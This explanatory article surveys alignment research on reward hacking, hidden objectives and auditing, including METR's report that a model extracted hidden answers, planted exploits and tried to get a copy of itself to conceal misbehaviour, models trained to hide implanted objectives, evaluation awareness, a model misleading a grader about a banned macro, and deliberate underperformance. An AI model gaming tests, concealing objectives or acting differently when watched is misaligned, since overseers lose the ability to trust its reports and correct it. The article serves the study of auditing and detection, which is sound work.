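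The leakage makes sense if inoculation is another case of equal reward. When every training prompt contains the instruction, the rules "misbehave when told to" and "misbehave in contexts like this one" fit the data equally well. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) added examples that separate the two. They repeated a clean 5% of the training data until it made up a quarter of the training, and gave it varied prompts with no instruction to misbehave. This reduced leakage in all six of their set-ups compared with ordinary inoculation. Repeating the clean examples as often but keeping the bad instruction on them helped less. Like the 2% of random coins, these examples work by showing the model what to do where the two rules lead to different behavior.

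### Reward hacking and a score that depends on it

A model is *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward by exploiting the way the reward is calculated instead of doing the intended task. For example, if the reward depends only on passing one test, a model can write a program that simply returns the value the test expects. That program earns the same reward as a general solution, even though the two are visibly different.

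If a model can solve a hard problem 30% of the time but can always pass the test by cheating, the objective "pass the test" earns more than three times as much reward as "solve the problem". Training then pushes the model towards cheating, whereas in CoinRun both objectives earned the same reward.

The same ambiguity affects measurements of what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about secret tests. The estimate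 depends on how METR treats the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these measurements as robust, and none of them measures only the model's ability to do the tasks. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures the ability to get a passing score, including by cheating. Discarding the runs can also skew the result, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks, and the model may have cheated most on the tasks it couldn't otherwise do.

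Using a more capable model doesn't solve this problem, because finding an exploit also takes skill. The evaluators wanted to know how well the model does the intended task, but a passing score shows only that its output met the scorer's criteria.

### Is it just a badly specified task?

One could argue that models like this have no objective of their own and simply do what the task literally rewards. A fair amount of evidence supports this view. METR believes that cheating rates depend partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. Wichers and colleagues describe inoculation as changing the instructions to match the reward, and once the two match, a model that writes code that does nothing but pass the test is following instructions. If the same output no longer suggests bad intentions once the request changes, the problem may have been the original request.

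But "badly specified" can mean two things. In the narrow sense, it means that the reward fails to capture what people want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates this from goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when the reward is perfect. In CoinRun, the agent earned points if and only if it got the coin, so the reward was correct and the view, in this narrow sense, is false for the clearest case on record.

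The training levels were part of the specification, and they did not establish whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level. The yellow gem example also fits this description well. This ambiguity is consistent with the claim that the agent learned a different objective, and it explains how the agent came to learn one.

Anyone who holds this view has to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules as well as why it exploited gaps. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows, which can't be blamed on vague wording. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If the model had thought the exploit was part of the job, it would have had little reason to hide it. Neither fact proves that the model has a stable objective such as "maximise the score". It could have learned a collection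 of habits that were rewarded in training, much as other models add numbers with a bag of heuristics.

A badly specified coding task doesn't explain why a model with emergent misalignment would praise Nazis. But a model that gives misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question mentions a class, and almost never otherwise, doesn't look like it is pursuing a single goal either. Dubiński and colleagues prefer the term "conditional personas".

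If poor specification fully explains the cheating, a clear rule against exploiting the scorer should stop it, even in unfamiliar tasks and when the model has no sign that anyone is checking. If the cheating continues, the wording wasn't the cause. If the cheating stops only where the model expects a check, the rule has taught the model when to behave, and a developer would see the same clean results as from a model trained to conceal an objective.

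## Auditing for an objective the answers do not show

An alignment audit is a search for unwanted behaviour or objectives in a model, usually before its developer releases it. To test whether audits work, researchers train a model to have an objective they know about and see if someone else can find it. They call such a model a *model organism*.

### A model directed at its reward

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built the best-known example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are models that score answers during reinforcement learning in place of human raters. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the researchers started from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and trained it in two stages:

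1. The model read documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Others weren't, such as a dislike of answers that recommend seeing a doctor.
2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases while concealing that it was doing so.

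An auditor who noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe would have found a behaviour but not the objective. Training like this could also produce 47 separate habits and no objective. The other five biases test for this, because the model had read about them but training had never rewarded it for exploiting them. The model would have a reason to exploit them if it were pursuing high reward-model scores, but not if it had only learned 47 habits.

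Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. After training the model on the documents, they trained it on pairs of answers to prefer whichever exploited more biases, and left out any example where one of the five held-out biases was relevant. The model then exploited the held-out biases more than it had after training on the documents alone. The increase must have come from training on other biases, which is good evidence that the model learned something more general than habits. When they instead trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers, it generalised less well, so similar training data doesn't always produce the same objective.

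The held-out biases don't fully identify the objective, though, because a model trying to do whatever the Oxford paper lists would behave the same way as one trying to get a high score. Testing the model on a bias it first reads about in its prompt could distinguish these objectives.

### How auditors found it

Four teams of people investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three found it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that not every team succeeded even after tens of hours of work.

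Access to the training data seems to have made the biggest difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes on this model, by people and by AI agents, relied crucially on that access. An auditor who searches the data for "reward model" can find the Oxford paper directly.

One tool for looking inside the model, a *sparse autoencoder*, may have depended on the same data. It breaks activations down into features, and Bricken and colleagues gave one to AI agents auditing this model. The agents could succeed when the autoencoder had been trained on the model's own data, but failed when its training data lacked the Oxford documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way of searching those documents.

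Two other techniques need only the model's outputs. Training had taught the model to conceal its objective when it answered as an assistant, so the auditors had it write as someone else. In *user persona sampling*, the model writes the user's next message. In *third-person sampling*, it continues a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. User persona sampling revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and third-person sampling did so in 11.4%. Even these low rates are useful because samples take little compute to generate. If samples are independent, 20 third-person samples have a 91% chance of including at least one that reveals such information, while user persona sampling would need about 200 samples for the same chance.

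Neither technique worked on the replication, where the rate fell to nearly zero once the researchers had trained the model against confessing. The researchers did find a feature in a standard sparse autoencoder that was active when the model exploited biases, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. It also responded to mentions of the Oxford paper, but in the original Llama model it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

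Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the original model to AI agents that had natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. The agents could identify the objective without access to the training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found this described as a known reward-model bias in the autoencoders' output.

The describer had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its information about the Oxford paper may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. Describers trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activation mattered. The distinction may not matter much to an auditor, since either source exposes what the model learned. The success rates also deserve some caution because the researchers had extended the marking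 scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model.

Agents that could search only the pretraining data, where the Oxford documents were, did better than agents that could also search the later training data. The second group spent most of their searches on the later data, apparently expecting the problem to come from there.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing auditing tools on one model can't show which of them work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another, "contextual optimism", is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

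The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model had shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using two methods. SFT had the model imitate answers that gave nothing away, and KTO also penalised answers that confessed. Before this training, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents confessed on about 51%. KTO, the stronger method, cut those rates to about 1% and 2%.

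The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten possible hidden behaviours, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The table gives average success rates across all 56 models.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A second model writes many openings, and the target continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
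| A second model sets up many conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many questions along with the first words of the answers | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adding a direction for honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

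The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. The five tools that do raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chatting alone to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were models trained on documents and then taught by imitation not to confess. On models trained with the stronger method against confession, the internal tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points.

The ranking partly reflects how the models were trained. Plain-text continuation succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group. Those models were trained on documents, so having them continue a document is a natural way to elicit what they learned. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and with KTO, no tool beat chatting alone by more than 2.1 points. Most of the 14 behaviours are tendencies rather than objectives, so to succeed, the agent usually has to find what the model does but not explain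 why.

### Why good evidence didn't always help

A tool can produce accurate evidence that the agent doesn't use well. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. When it was offered plain-text continuation without a second model to write prompts, it never tried the tool in two thirds of the runs. Other tools distracted the agent. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

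The third reason is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence. One model wrote programs that returned the expected test results for impossible problems and presented them as complete solutions. A sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming in the model's activations, which is a strong clue for anyone who already knows the behaviour. The agent did not know it, and asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

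A tool could help a great deal when it suggested a specific question. In one group of models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone. It found it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder that showed features about AI governance, and in 14 with activation oracles. None of the internal tools helped with contextual optimism. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated different users. This raised success to 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

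These results depend on a fairly small auditor model, and the researchers expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

*Model diffing* means comparing two versions of a model to find what changed. An auditor who has the version from before fine-tuning can ignore most of what the two versions share.

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* applies this to the weights in AuditBench. Singular value decomposition splits the change in a weight matrix into simple parts, in order of size:

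W(fine-tuned) − W(original) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a direction, and each σ is the size of the corresponding part of the change. In the AuditBench models, one part was often much larger than the rest. The post's hypothesis is that the largest part encodes the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones encode the training against confessing it. If so, an auditor who keeps only the largest part gets a model that still has the behaviour but no longer hides it.

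An auditor that questioned these reduced models succeeded 85–98% of the time when the models had been trained on documents, but only 18–38% of the time when they had been trained on conversations, about the same as chatting alone. This is probably because models trained on conversations rarely confessed even before they learned to conceal anything, so removing the concealment helps little. The post used GPT-5 as its auditor, so its results aren't directly comparable with those for AuditBench's other tools. Its hypothesis about the parts is unconfirmed.

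The method also did poorly on the model that exploits reward-model biases. When the method kept one part, the auditor identified none of the 52 biases. When it kept three parts, the auditor identified three biases and began to mention reward models. The audited model had learned many behaviours, which may have spread the change over more parts.

Diffing can also work from outputs. In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) exaggerate the differences between two models' next-token scores, which brings out words that the fine-tuned model would otherwise rarely produce. They report that this matches the weight method. If the original model isn't available, a model with a safety prompt can be used for comparison.

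Kocher and colleagues don't generate any text from the altered scores. They run both models on ordinary web text and count which tokens fine-tuning boosts most often:

change for token v = score from the fine-tuned model − score from the original model

A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. Searching for words with raised scores in models with implanted biases turned up words related to about a third of the biases, though nobody had tested for any of them.

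The more elaborate methods aren't always better. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved method based on a language model did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* recommends letting an agent write its own prompts to compare two models, because a fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences. Another approach is to train an add-on that gets models to report what they have learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that this add-on beat all the AuditBench tools it was compared with.

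### When the task is to pass the test

A model may behave well in an audit because it recognises the audit. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test will give the same answers whether its objective is to behave well always or only when tested.

If a model recognises a share a of the situations it meets, its rate of good behaviour is

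P(good) = a × P(good | recognised) + (1 − a) × P(good | not recognised)

Suppose a model always behaves well when it thinks it is being tested and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of test scenarios, it misbehaves in 2% of tests. If it mistakes 4% of real use for a test, it misbehaves in 9.6% of real use, nearly five times the rate measured in tests.

Auditors usually detect a model's awareness of being tested when the model mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't mention. In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and that Kyle is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him in one transcript and wrote nothing about being tested, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate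 me".

To measure this more widely, they took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and described the activation at each one. A transcript counted as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They applied this to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities:

- The measured rate was above 5% on ten of the 16. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.
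- The model mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, the blackmail test.
- In real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts. Both were conversations about designing evaluations.

A rule that counts a transcript as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test is sensitive to errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. The comparison with real use helps, but 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate only slightly above 5% isn't clearly different from real use.

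Two experiments are evidence that the results are not just noise. In the first, the researchers added a direction for evaluation awareness to the model's activations, and the measured rate rose on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the direction lowered the rate. In the second, they had Claude rewrite test prompts to look more like ordinary requests, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a lab. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven rewritten evaluations, although several of the differences were within the noise.

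The researchers don't treat the rate as the probability that the model thinks it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the rate was lower than the rate at which the model said it was being tested, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The researchers could also have asked the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, but it might have worked out the answer from clues it hadn't used before, or answered dishonestly.

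The measurements are good evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes represented that it was being tested without mentioning it, but they don't establish that it would have behaved worse without that representation. On a chemistry question, for example, recognising the benchmark needn't change the answer. The figures all come from Anthropic's work on its own model, using a tool Anthropic developed.

In its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a clearer case of a model responding to a presumed grader. The task prohibited macros, but the model used one and added a variable to its script stating that it hadn't. According to descriptions of its activations, the model was treating the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though it never wrote this. The output itself shows that the model broke the rule, and the descriptions add a possible motive.

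### What a clean audit is worth

Implanted objectives may be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves signs of that subject even when the model processes unrelated text. Mixing ordinary chat data into the training weakened the signs. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that these signs may make their models easier to audit. Kocher and colleagues tested their method with up to twice as much ordinary data as fine-tuning data, and it still did better than the earlier method.

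Implanted objectives could also be harder to find than natural ones in some ways, since a model with a natural objective might not have been trained on thousands of examples of how to avoid confessing it. AuditBench argues that nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like future ones, so tools should be required to work on many kinds. That is sensible, but it means that the 86.6% on the easiest models and the failure of every tool to help much on the hardest ones are both relevant to a real audit.

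The more direct reply is to test methods on behaviour that nobody implanted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a small random share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. Their idea is that a model which already has the behaviour will pick it up more easily. They measure

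recovery = behaviour after training a share of the weights / behaviour after training all of them

An earlier search found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, recovery was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were based on, using examples that were merely related to the hidden behaviour. But the auditor still has to suspect something close to the right behaviour, and the researchers haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

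Audits of real Claude models have also found the causes of behaviours that arose naturally. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

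In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. A scorer that checked only the number would have marked it correct. Two separate methods suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. In both cases, researchers noticed something odd in the outputs first, so neither is an example of finding an objective that ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal.

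Auditors in these experiments also know there is something to find. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, and the agent must list ten candidates whatever it sees, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. A game that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025 did include harmless models. The auditors had five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and had to work out which models were doing this and on which tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, according to Kocher and colleagues.

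A clean result is more reassuring when the audit is more likely to find a problem that exists. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 86.6% of hidden behaviours, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.5%. If it finds 22.2%, the average across tools for the hardest AuditBench models, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

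Even a thorough search covers only the kinds of situation the auditor tries. If 3,000 independent prompts of some kind produce no bad behaviour, an auditor can be 95% confident that the rate for prompts of that kind is below about 0.1%. That limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt. For example, 3,000 clean answers to members of the public would provide almost no evidence about whether a model behaves differently for people who work at Anthropic.
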